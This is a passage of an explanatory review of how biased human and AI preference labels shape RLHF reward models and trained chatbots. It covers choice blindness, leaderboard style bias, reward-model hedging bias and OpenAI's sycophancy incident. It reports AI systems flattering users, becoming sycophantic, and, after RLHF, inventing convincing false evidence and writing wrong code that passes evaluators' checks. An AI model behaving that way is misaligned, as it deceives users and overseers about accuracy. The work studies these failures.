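Developers could try to find halos by asking annotators why they preferred an answer. Nisbett and Wilson's students were poor at identifying what had influenced them, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators do any better. The method comes from research on "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched their choice. When Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of faces, the participants noticed only 13 per cent of the switches at the time.

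Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI responses from a public preference dataset. They read the two responses side by side and clicked on the one they thought was better. After half of the pairs, a new page showed one response labelled as their choice and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

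The 50 annotators objected to only 18 of the 200 switches (9 per cent), and 39 of them objected to none. Wu used language models to sort the explanations, then checked the results by hand.

| What the annotator wrote after a switch | Share of the 200 switches |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
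| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected | 21% |
| Gave only vague praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

In one case, an annotator chose a response that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the switch, the page showed a response saying that Lucifer was a planet. The annotator praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". Believing they had picked this response may have made it seem more accurate, although we don't know what they would have said otherwise.

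Only the 21 per cent who gave reasons for the rejected response clearly justified a choice they had not made. Wu interprets reasons that fitted the real choice as a sign of implicit memory, but these annotators may have consciously remembered what they had liked and written without rereading the page. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the switches, many only in a questionnaire at the end, so some may have noticed a switch and taken it for a technical fault.

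The responses may also have seemed about equally good. Participants agreed with the collection's original labels only 56 per cent of the time, not much more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Someone with hardly any preference has little reason to remember which response they chose.

Wu's result mainly counts against relying on written explanations, since some people will fluently explain a preference they never expressed. The explanations that followed unnoticed switches looked just like the genuine ones in length and in the time people took to write them. The 91 per cent of switches that nobody objected to is not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong, because ordinary annotation software records the click and doesn't switch the responses afterwards. Wu also didn't test whether people would have made the same choice again.

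Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models, telling each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this when their earlier reasoning was visible. When only their choice was visible, some accepted it much more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 52 per cent. So some models' apparent self-knowledge depended on being able to reread what they had written.

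### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu next tested how much damage wrong labels would do. He took the same collection of about 160,000 labelled pairs, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of them, and trained reward models on the result. He then tested the models on pairs whose labels he had not changed.

A little algebra shows what to expect. Suppose that annotators prefer response X to response Y with probability p, and that someone swaps a share s of the labels at random. The share of labels that favour X becomes

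(1 − s)p + s(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½).

As long as s, the share of labels swapped, is below one half, the majority still favours the same response, but by a smaller margin. If 90 per cent of labels favour X and 16 per cent of all labels are swapped at random, about 77 per cent still favour X. A reward model that learns the gap between two scores as the logarithm of the odds would still rank X above Y, but the gap would fall from 2.2 to 1.2.

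Wu's results were similar. The average gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when he swapped about 16 per cent of the labels for a reward model with 86 million parameters, and about 33 per cent for one with 2 billion. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scored the preferred response higher, changed much less, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the problem. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when he swapped 10 per cent of labels, and by 4.5 points when he swapped 30 per cent.

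The choice of pairs also mattered. Swapping the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps changed 40 per cent of the smaller model's preferences, compared with 23 per cent for the pairs with the largest gaps. Wu argues that annotators' choices are least stable when the gap is small, but his evidence comes from the language models, not from the 50 annotators.

He also had a chatbot write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. The reward model trained with half the labels swapped picked responses that were no better than random ones, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. This is unsurprising, since swapping half the labels leaves no information in them. But the corrupted reward model gave its picks higher and higher scores as it had more responses to choose from, so anyone relying on those scores would have thought the responses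 were steadily improving.

Both reward models were small by current standards, and Wu did not train a chatbot on their scores. The original labels already contained mistakes, so the total share of wrong labels was higher than the share he swapped.

A halo also differs from random swaps because it pushes labels in one direction. Suppose annotators choose the more accurate of two answers 60 per cent of the time when both have the same tone. If a confident tone doubles the odds that they choose an answer, and only the less accurate answer has it, they will choose the accurate one about 43 per cent of the time. Most of their choices are now wrong, so collecting more labels from the same annotators will only make the reward model more likely to score the less accurate answer higher.

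## Which traits preference data reward

Researchers can look for one-sided patterns like this in existing preference labels from annotators and leaderboard voters, by checking which kinds of response tend to win across thousands of labels. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit for this purpose. A later revision of the paper covers newer models.

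### How the toolkit measures a trait

The toolkit starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each pair without seeing the person's choice. For each of 40 traits, such as being verbose or complimenting the user's question, it selects the response that shows the trait more, or marks the trait as applying to neither or equally to both.

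The toolkit then compares Gemini's answers with the person's choices, using Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of pairs in which the person chose the response that Gemini named, and p_e is the share we would expect by chance. The toolkit shuffles the order of the responses, so p_e is one half and κ is simply 2p_o − 1. Pairs in which Gemini named neither response, or both, don't count towards kappa. Findeis and colleagues multiply kappa by "relevance", the share of all pairs in which Gemini did name one response, to get a measure they call strength:

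strength = κ × relevance.

Strength runs from −1 to 1. Of every 100 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, about 71 differed in how structured their formatting was. Voters chose the more structured response in about 44 of these and the less structured one in about 27. The difference is 17 pairs in 100, which gives a strength of 0.17.

### What Chatbot Arena voters favoured

The Arena results come from 10,000 English conversations between June and August 2024. The last column of the table converts kappa back into a percentage.

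| Trait | Strength | Pairs that differed in the trait | How often voters then chose the response with more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 0.17 | 71% | 62% |
| Verbosity | 0.16 | 96% | 58% |
| Factual correctness | 0.11 | 30% | 68% |
| Confident statements | 0.10 | 43% | 62% |
| Conciseness | −0.09 | 47% | 40% |
| Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty | −0.05 | 27% | 41% |
| Refusing to answer | −0.05 | 7% | 13% |

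When two responses differed in factual correctness, voters chose the more correct one at a higher rate than they chose the more structured one when formatting differed. Formatting comes first in the strength column because far more pairs differed in it, not because voters cared more about headings than about facts.

The figure for correctness depends on Gemini's labels, though, and correctness was one of the traits it labelled least reliably. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs for ten traits. When both they and Gemini marked a trait as applying, they chose the same response 88 per cent of the time on average, but only 64 per cent for factual correctness. Gemini also tended to label the same response as more correct, more structured, more verbose and more confident. Those qualities may really occur together, or Gemini may be prone to a halo effect too.

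Voters have also favoured formatting since 2024. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government leaderboard. Their statistical model accounted for which chatbots wrote the two responses. A response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19 per cent higher odds of winning when the model also accounted for other formatting, and 11 per cent when it accounted for length and language as well. Responses with more varied vocabulary had 17 per cent higher odds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, on another leaderboard, also found that users strongly preferred longer and more formatted responses.

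A fixed list of traits can miss something that matters to voters. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, avoided this by training a small neural network to find regular differences between paired responses and having a language model describe each one. They left out questions with objectively correct answers and controlled for length. In their Arena data, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31.

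### How preferences differ between datasets

Findeis and colleagues also analysed two collections, PRISM and MultiPref. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, mostly on controversial topics or questions of values. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses, each labelled by two expert annotators, two non-experts and an AI model. The table gives the strength of each trait, using only human labels.

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
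|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Confident statements | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Politeness | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Formal language | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Ethical considerations | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Conciseness | −0.09 | −0.23 | −0.29 |

Politeness made almost no difference to Arena voters, even though the responses differed in politeness in 42 per cent of the pairs they judged. PRISM annotators chose the more polite response about 63 per cent of the time. The difference between the two groups could be because people want more courtesy when they discuss abortion or religion than when they ask for help with a spreadsheet, or because different people took part.

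A low strength for a trait can mean that people had few chances to express a preference, rather than that they cared less about it. PRISM's strength for formatting is lower than Arena's, but only 20 per cent of its pairs differed in structure. When they did, annotators chose the more structured response about 73 per cent of the time, which is more often than Arena voters did.

Raters' preferences sometimes conflict. Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters tended to reject refusals, while annotators for HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, tended to reject responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. Reddit users favoured slang, while PRISM annotators favoured a neutral, formal tone. PRISM annotators also marked down definitive opinions, although Findeis and colleagues found that they favoured confident statements. People may want a chatbot to sound sure of its facts but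 not to push opinions on contested issues such as abortion.

In MultiPref, experts and non-experts favoured much the same traits, but experts favoured them less strongly. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 in the labels of the AI annotator, GPT-4 Turbo. For structured formatting, the figures were 0.22 and 0.23 for experts, 0.25 and 0.26 for non-experts, and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. The gaps are modest, even though these traits are among those on which the annotators differed most.

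Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI models may follow simpler rules than experts. An expert who notices a subtle mistake will sometimes choose the shorter, plainer response because of it, which would lower the strength of every surface trait. But careless labelling by an expert would have the same effect, because random choices move every strength towards zero.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

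A developer that knows what voters favour can build a model to suit them. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, another name for Chatbot Arena, as quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison in *llama 4*. The score put that version in second place, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but it was not the version people could download.

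LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and said Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's responses as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

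Findeis and colleagues gave the released model the same prompts and had Gemini compare the two versions' responses. This time, strength measured how reliably a trait distinguished the experimental version from the released one. It was 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italic text, 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.92 for complimenting the user's question and −0.75 for conciseness. The 0.95 for enthusiasm means that the experimental version was more enthusiastic in at least 95 of every 100 pairs.

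Voters who found the experimental version warm and eager may have judged it correctly. But the downloadable model had a very different manner, so anyone who expected it to behave the same way was wrong.

This comparison doesn't show which traits earned the votes. In the 2024 Arena data, enthusiasm had a strength of 0.03 and complimenting the user 0.02, far below verbosity and formatting. If voters' tastes had stayed the same, the responses' length and layout probably helped more than the flattery. But few ordinary pairs differ in enthusiasm as much as these two versions did, and the versions may also have differed in accuracy.

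Luck could have contributed too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also enters models.) Even if all 27 variants were equally good, their scores would differ by chance, and we would expect the best score to be about two standard errors too high. If the variants differed in manner, picking the top one would also select for the manner voters liked.

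### Whether AI judges avoid these biases

GPT-4 Turbo's labels in MultiPref suggest that style still influences judgments when AI judges replace people. These judges can also add biases from their own training.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had 11 models judge which of two responses was safer. They used 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other dangerous subjects. In one test, they paired a response with a copy that began with an apology. For example, the copy might open with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then supply the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The two are equally unsafe, so the judge should call it a tie.

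Most judges preferred the copy with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose it as the safer one. The paper's headline figure, that apologetic wording can skew preferences by up to 98 per cent, comes from that one judge's results on this test. GPT-4o preferred the apologetic copy by 83 points (the share of pairs that copy won minus the share it lost). Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R preferred the copy without the apology by 49 points.

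A more realistic test compared responses from two different models, with an apology added to all of one model's responses. The apology raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 6 with the larger Llama 3 model and 1 with Mistral Large. An apology can change which response a judge prefers, but does so much less often when the responses differ in other ways. The order of the responses often had a larger effect, shifting one judge's results by 29 points.

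Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant think judges pick up this bias because models usually apologise when they refuse an unsafe request. In ordinary data, an apology is therefore a fairly good sign that the rest of the response is safe, but not when the model apologises and then complies anyway. Nobody showed the altered responses to people, so we don't know whether people would have judged them better. All 11 judges are also old models now.

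The results for length are more reassuring. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model lengthen responses without changing their content, and the judges' win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. GPT-4 Turbo's labels in MultiPref strongly favoured verbose responses, but those responses may have contained more information. The tasks also differed, since Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges were assessing safety and had little reason to reward extra detail.

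AI judges may favour hedging where people don't. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset of responses about images, rated by OpenAI's GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be", as the rejected ones. Arena voters, by contrast, tended to disfavour responses that admitted uncertainty. But a blurry photograph often warrants a hedge, so GPT-4V may have favoured caution that was justified.

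### Why a trait might win votes

None of these correlations reveals why a person chose a response. Findeis and colleagues say that a trait is "encouraged" when it goes with winning, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Taste: the rater likes the trait for its own sake. Someone who wants numbered steps and gets them isn't making a mistake.
- Valid evidence: the trait really does go with a quality that the rater can't easily check. For example, a longer answer about a visa application may be more likely to mention the form that the applicant needs.
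- Mistaken inference: the rater takes the trait as a sign of a quality, such as knowledge or honesty, that it doesn't indicate, or indicates less well than the rater thinks.

All three can be at work in one choice. Suppose a rater likes a trait for itself by an amount a for each unit of it, and cares about accuracy by an amount b. Each unit of the trait really goes with β more accuracy, but the rater assumes β′. The trait's total effect on the rater's preference is a + bβ′, which we can rewrite as

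a + bβ + b(β′ − β).

The terms stand for taste, valid evidence and mistaken inference. Preference data give only their total, so a dataset in which raters strongly prefer confident answers looks the same whether confidence predicts accuracy well or not at all. Measuring β requires fact-checking the answers. Telling raters that two responses are equally accurate would help isolate a, since any remaining preference for the confident one would be closer to taste.

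Annotators' explanations of their choices give some evidence of which traits they reward. Movva and colleagues had an AI judge compare 5,000 written explanations with the traits that distinguished each pair of responses. It found that 60 per cent of the explanations matched at least one of those traits, compared with 33 per cent for traits chosen at random. But Wu's participants readily explained choices they had never made, so a match may only show what an annotator noticed.

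Taste and valid evidence of quality both seem plausible reasons for voters to prefer formatted answers. Headings make a long answer easier to use, and a well-organised answer may also be a better one. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that adjusting rankings for style makes them agree better with benchmarks of ability, which we might expect it to do if voters' liking for bold text were simply an error.

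The preference for longer responses probably reflects both useful detail and raters' use of length as a sign of quality. Experts can check more of the content themselves, so they have less need to rely on length, which could explain why they favoured it slightly less than non-experts. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, separates wins due to effectiveness from wins due to length or flattery. In its data, the first kind outnumbered the second by about 2.5 to 1, and longer responses did not win overall. Feedback Forensics doesn't hold content constant, so some of the verbosity it finds voters rewarding may be useful detail.

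The evidence that raters infer wrongly is strongest for confidence, because Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers, although the researchers had found more. Still, some of the Arena voters' preference for confident answers could be justified if chatbots tend to sound more confident when they are right.

Admitting uncertainty is harder to interpret. If a chatbot is guessing, "I'm not sure" is the honest answer, and a rater who takes it for incompetence has misread the chatbot's character. But a chatbot can also say this to avoid a question it could have answered. Movva and colleagues found that responses in HH-RLHF were 14 points less likely to win if they expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. They treated the two as one trait, so we can't tell how often annotators were rejecting honesty rather than evasion.

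## From biased labels to the reward model and the trained model

An annotator who rejects an honest "I'm not sure" adds one label to a collection of many thousands. The developer then fits a reward model to the whole collection, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as

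P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. This is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. With equal scores, each response has an even chance. A lead of one point gives A a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95 per cent. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. If 73 per cent of them chose A, the best-fitting lead is about one point, whatever their reasons were.

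### What a rater values and what a rater believes

A rater can want the right things and still reward the wrong response. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, express this with two sums. They describe an AI's behaviour as a set of features, each present to some degree. The true value of a piece of behaviour x, which they call its return, is

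G(x) = Σ λᵢ(x) · vᵢ,

where λᵢ(x) is how far feature i is really present and vᵢ is how much the rater values it. The rater's feedback is

F(x) = Σ εᵢ(x) · vᵢ,

where εᵢ(x) is how far the rater believes the feature is present. The values are the same in both sums, so any difference between them comes from mistaken beliefs. In an experiment from 2017 that Lang and Forré cite, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had taken hold.

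Lang and Forré give the correctness of a mathematical proof as one example of a feature, and a rater may not be competent to judge it. Honesty fits their model just as well, because a rater usually has to infer it from the text.

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a rater values correctness at 2 and honesty at 1. One chatbot is guessing but states firmly that they are safe, which is wrong. Another replies that it thinks they interact but isn't certain, which is right and reflects how unsure it is. These numbers are invented:

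| | Confident wrong answer | Hedged right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real correctness and honesty | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| True value | 0 | 3 |
| Believed correctness and honesty | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.5 |
| Rater's score | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The rater judges the wrong answer to be better by 0.6, so by the Bradley-Terry formula the rater prefers it 65 per cent of the time. A rater who knew the real features would prefer it only 5 per cent of the time.

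The wrong answer comes out ahead only if the rater makes both mistakes. The probability of choosing it would fall to 31 per cent if the rater misjudged only correctness, and to 17 per cent if the rater misjudged only honesty. A halo effect makes the two mistakes more likely to occur together, because the same firm tone raises the rater's judgement of both qualities.

A reward model trained on many such choices would learn to score the wrong answer 0.6 points higher.

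Lang and Forré propose modelling the rater's beliefs to interpret the feedback. In the example, a developer who knew the rater's beliefs and scores could write 0.8c + 0.9h = 2.5 and 0.7c + 0.5h = 1.9, where c and h are the values of correctness and honesty. The only solution is c = 2 and h = 1, and the developer could then apply these values to the answers' real features. They prove that the method works in general if some weighted combination of the believed features gives the real features of any possible behaviour.

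A strong halo effect would violate that condition. If a rater always believed an answer was exactly as honest as it was correct, the feedback would determine only the sum c + h, not how much correctness the rater would give up for honesty.

Preference labels also contain less information than scores. A single pair would give only the equation 0.1c + 0.4h = 0.6, which has infinitely many solutions, so the developer would need at least one more pair. The basic theory assumes that the developer knows the real features of every answer. That is a strong assumption for honesty, because a developer who could measure it reliably would need raters much less.

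### Why more labels don't remove a shared error

Random mistakes largely cancel out over many labels, but a bias that most raters share, such as trust in a firm tone, does not. A million labels from people with the beliefs in the example would only measure more precisely how much they prefer the wrong answer.

Raters' working conditions might have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under prolonged stress may start to favour different responses, such as those offering immediate and intense emotional support. Averaging would cancel these changes if they came and went at random, but not if they lasted and shifted annotators' preferences in the same direction, even if every annotator worked independently.

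Shared conditions can also make annotators' errors correlate, so that each extra label adds less information. If the errors in n labels have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the average of those labels is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent labels. At a correlation of .05, 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but have no data yet on whether stress changes preference labels.

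In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found some evidence from two RLHF datasets that annotators' inconsistency leans in a particular direction rather than being random. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of these changes may not be corrections, because leaving annotators out also removes their opinions.

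### How training enlarges the error

Training a chatbot on the reward model's scores can turn a mild bias into a strong one. RLHF usually aims for a high reward while penalising the chatbot for straying too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process, in which the trained model's probability of writing response y is proportional to

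p(y) · e^(β · r(y)).

Here p(y) is the original probability and β is how hard the training pushes for reward. If one response scores higher than another by some gap, training multiplies the odds in its favour by e^(β · gap).

Suppose the chatbot originally gave the confident wrong answer about the medicines 20 per cent of the time and the hedged right one 80 per cent of the time. If the wrong answer's reward is 0.6 higher, its share rises to 31 per cent when β is 1, 83 per cent when β is 5 and 99 per cent when β is 10. A chatbot trained with a high β can therefore give the wrong answer almost every time, even though raters preferred it only 65 per cent of the time.

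Optimisation of this kind changes how often the model gives responses that it already writes. When the pressure is weak, a response's share changes by about β · q(1 − q) · gap, where q is its original share, so a model that almost never gives the wrong answer will hardly change.

A reward model can favour corrections even when annotators usually favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, the reward model's average preference depends on the average log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the agreeing response wins). Suppose agreement wins 60 per cent of the time in nine kinds of comparison, but only 1 per cent in a tenth, where the flattery is absurd. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the first nine and −4.6 in the tenth, so their average is slightly negative and the reward model will score corrections higher on average.

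Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. For each prompt that contained a user's mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses received the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then had a chatbot write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average reward and reduced it where corrections did.

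These results don't explain why annotators would favour agreement. They may find it more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as happens on Chatbot Arena. Their experiments didn't test this conjecture.

### Reward models and hedged answers

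Hedging is the cue with the most direct evidence from reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one at the top of a leading benchmark, on questions with known answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of the responses. All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to the right answer reduced their accuracy at scoring that answer above a wrong one by an average of 22.6 per cent.

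Scoring a direct right answer above a hedged right answer is reasonable, and Fein and colleagues count it as correct. The scoring is wrong when a hedge keeps a right answer from scoring above a wrong one, as happened with the question about medicines.

Fein and colleagues did not trace this fault to particular labels, and a reward model's bias can differ from the raters' bias. In their results, for example, an older reward model favoured long answers, as many annotators do. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove that preference, and those models penalised long answers, even when the long answer was right and the short one was wrong.

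*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias by attaching different confidence scores to identical responses. The reward models favoured the version with the higher confidence score, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the response.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined hedging at more stages of the process. In its first experiment, 25 people saw trivia questions with only the beginning of an AI's answer, and decided whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. They relied on the AI nearly 90 per cent of the time when it used a phrase expressing certainty, and looked the answer up about 90 per cent of the time when it used one expressing doubt. They treated plain statements, such as "The answer is (A)", much like expressions of certainty.

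The researchers then examined four preference datasets and an existing reward model trained on them. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.0 per cent of rejected responses and 4.5 per cent of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so annotators seem to have disliked doubt rather than liked displays of confidence. The reward model scored plain statements 4.0 on average, expressions of certainty 0.8 and expressions of doubt −1.9. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, chatbots trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often than doubt, while versions trained without it expressed doubt more often.

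By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between 4.0 and −1.9 means a person would choose the plain statement more than 99 per cent of the time. The annotators' preference was far weaker: they chose responses that expressed doubt only 9 per cent less often than plain ones. The reward model may have exaggerated their preference. But the test used phrases such as "I think it's" without a complete answer, and the model's scores for such unusual inputs may be a poor guide to its scores for normal ones.

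### When approval rises but accuracy doesn't

If a reward model shares raters' weaknesses, training on it could make a chatbot better at persuading people than at answering questions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two small models of the time. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

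The researchers trained the first model in two ways, with a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments and with one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the set. These tests imitated the few simple tests people tended to write when checking a program.

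They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program. The table shows how often these evaluators accepted a wrong output as correct. It covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
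| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in the first and last rows as 24.1 and 18.3 per cent, but they are percentage points. Overall, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after RLHF, while the share of correct outputs barely rose.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes for passage questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards. But the outputs had changed. Before RLHF, the model answering passage questions often contradicted itself or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and defended wrong answers more consistently. After RLHF, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could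 pass all the tests an evaluator thought of, even when it was wrong.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The passage results support the full sequence from human judgements to a reward model to a trained model that misleads people. The programming result supports only part of it, because that experiment didn't train a reward model on human labels. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators whether each output was correct, not whether the model seemed honest or competent, so their study can't show whether trait inferences played any part.

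### Training for warmth

Developers can also train a chatbot to show a trait that people like. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests what else this training changes. The researchers collected 3,667 ChatGPT responses from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewrites.

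On questions with checkable answers, the warm models were wrong more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The difference was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for trivia. (The abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief.

Retraining alone doesn't seem to explain the extra errors. When three of the models were instead trained on cold rewrites of the same responses, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which did worse on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those tests could have missed the extra errors.

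The study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, used no preference labels, so it doesn't show that raters' errors make chatbots less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations for the link between warmth and error. Raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness when the original models were trained, or people's writing may often put kindness before frankness. The first explanation needs better evidence, since Arena voters in 2024 hardly favoured politeness.

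Still, the result matters for any rater who treats a warm manner as a sign of honesty. Training chatbots to be warmer could make warmth a misleading cue, even if warm chatbots were once as reliable as others.

### Two faults that OpenAI traced to reward signals

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

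OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' ratings had probably amplified the problem.

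Shapira and colleagues expect the preference for agreement to be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, as users do when they press the thumbs-up button. OpenAI tried the update with a small group of users, who liked it. That trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a fault that pleased users would have improved the trial results as well as the reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users.

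This case is good evidence that a poorly balanced set of rewards can change a widely used chatbot. It is weaker evidence about how people infer traits, because a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user thought the chatbot was honest or just enjoyed the compliment.

Later OpenAI models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces this to the reward signal for "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality meant to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same task. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

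OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures also increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The company thinks the habit then reinforced itself, as outputs containing goblins became training examples for later models. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

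The goblins show that a reward meant for a broad trait can favour a superficial sign of it, and that the effect can spread to settings where nobody applied the reward. A reward for seeming honest might similarly favour some stock phrase, which would be harder to notice than the goblins were. The goblins can't count as an example of rater error, though, because OpenAI doesn't say whether human judgements shaped the Nerdy reward.

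### The missing study

No one seems to have asked annotators what they infer about a chatbot's character, trained a reward model on the same annotators' choices, and checked whether their mistaken inferences affect its scores. The evidence for each step comes from separate studies with different people, models and tasks.

Some researchers have recorded impressions and preferences together, but only to evaluate outputs. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared answers to questions from online platforms, judging which looked more like the work of a real user and which they would prefer to like or endorse. In the vibe-testing study by Itzhak and colleagues, the six graduate students compared responses for tone and anthropomorphism and gave an overall preference. Neither study asked about honesty. Findeis and colleagues analysed far more choices, but an AI model labelled the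 traits afterwards, so their data don't show what the voters inferred.

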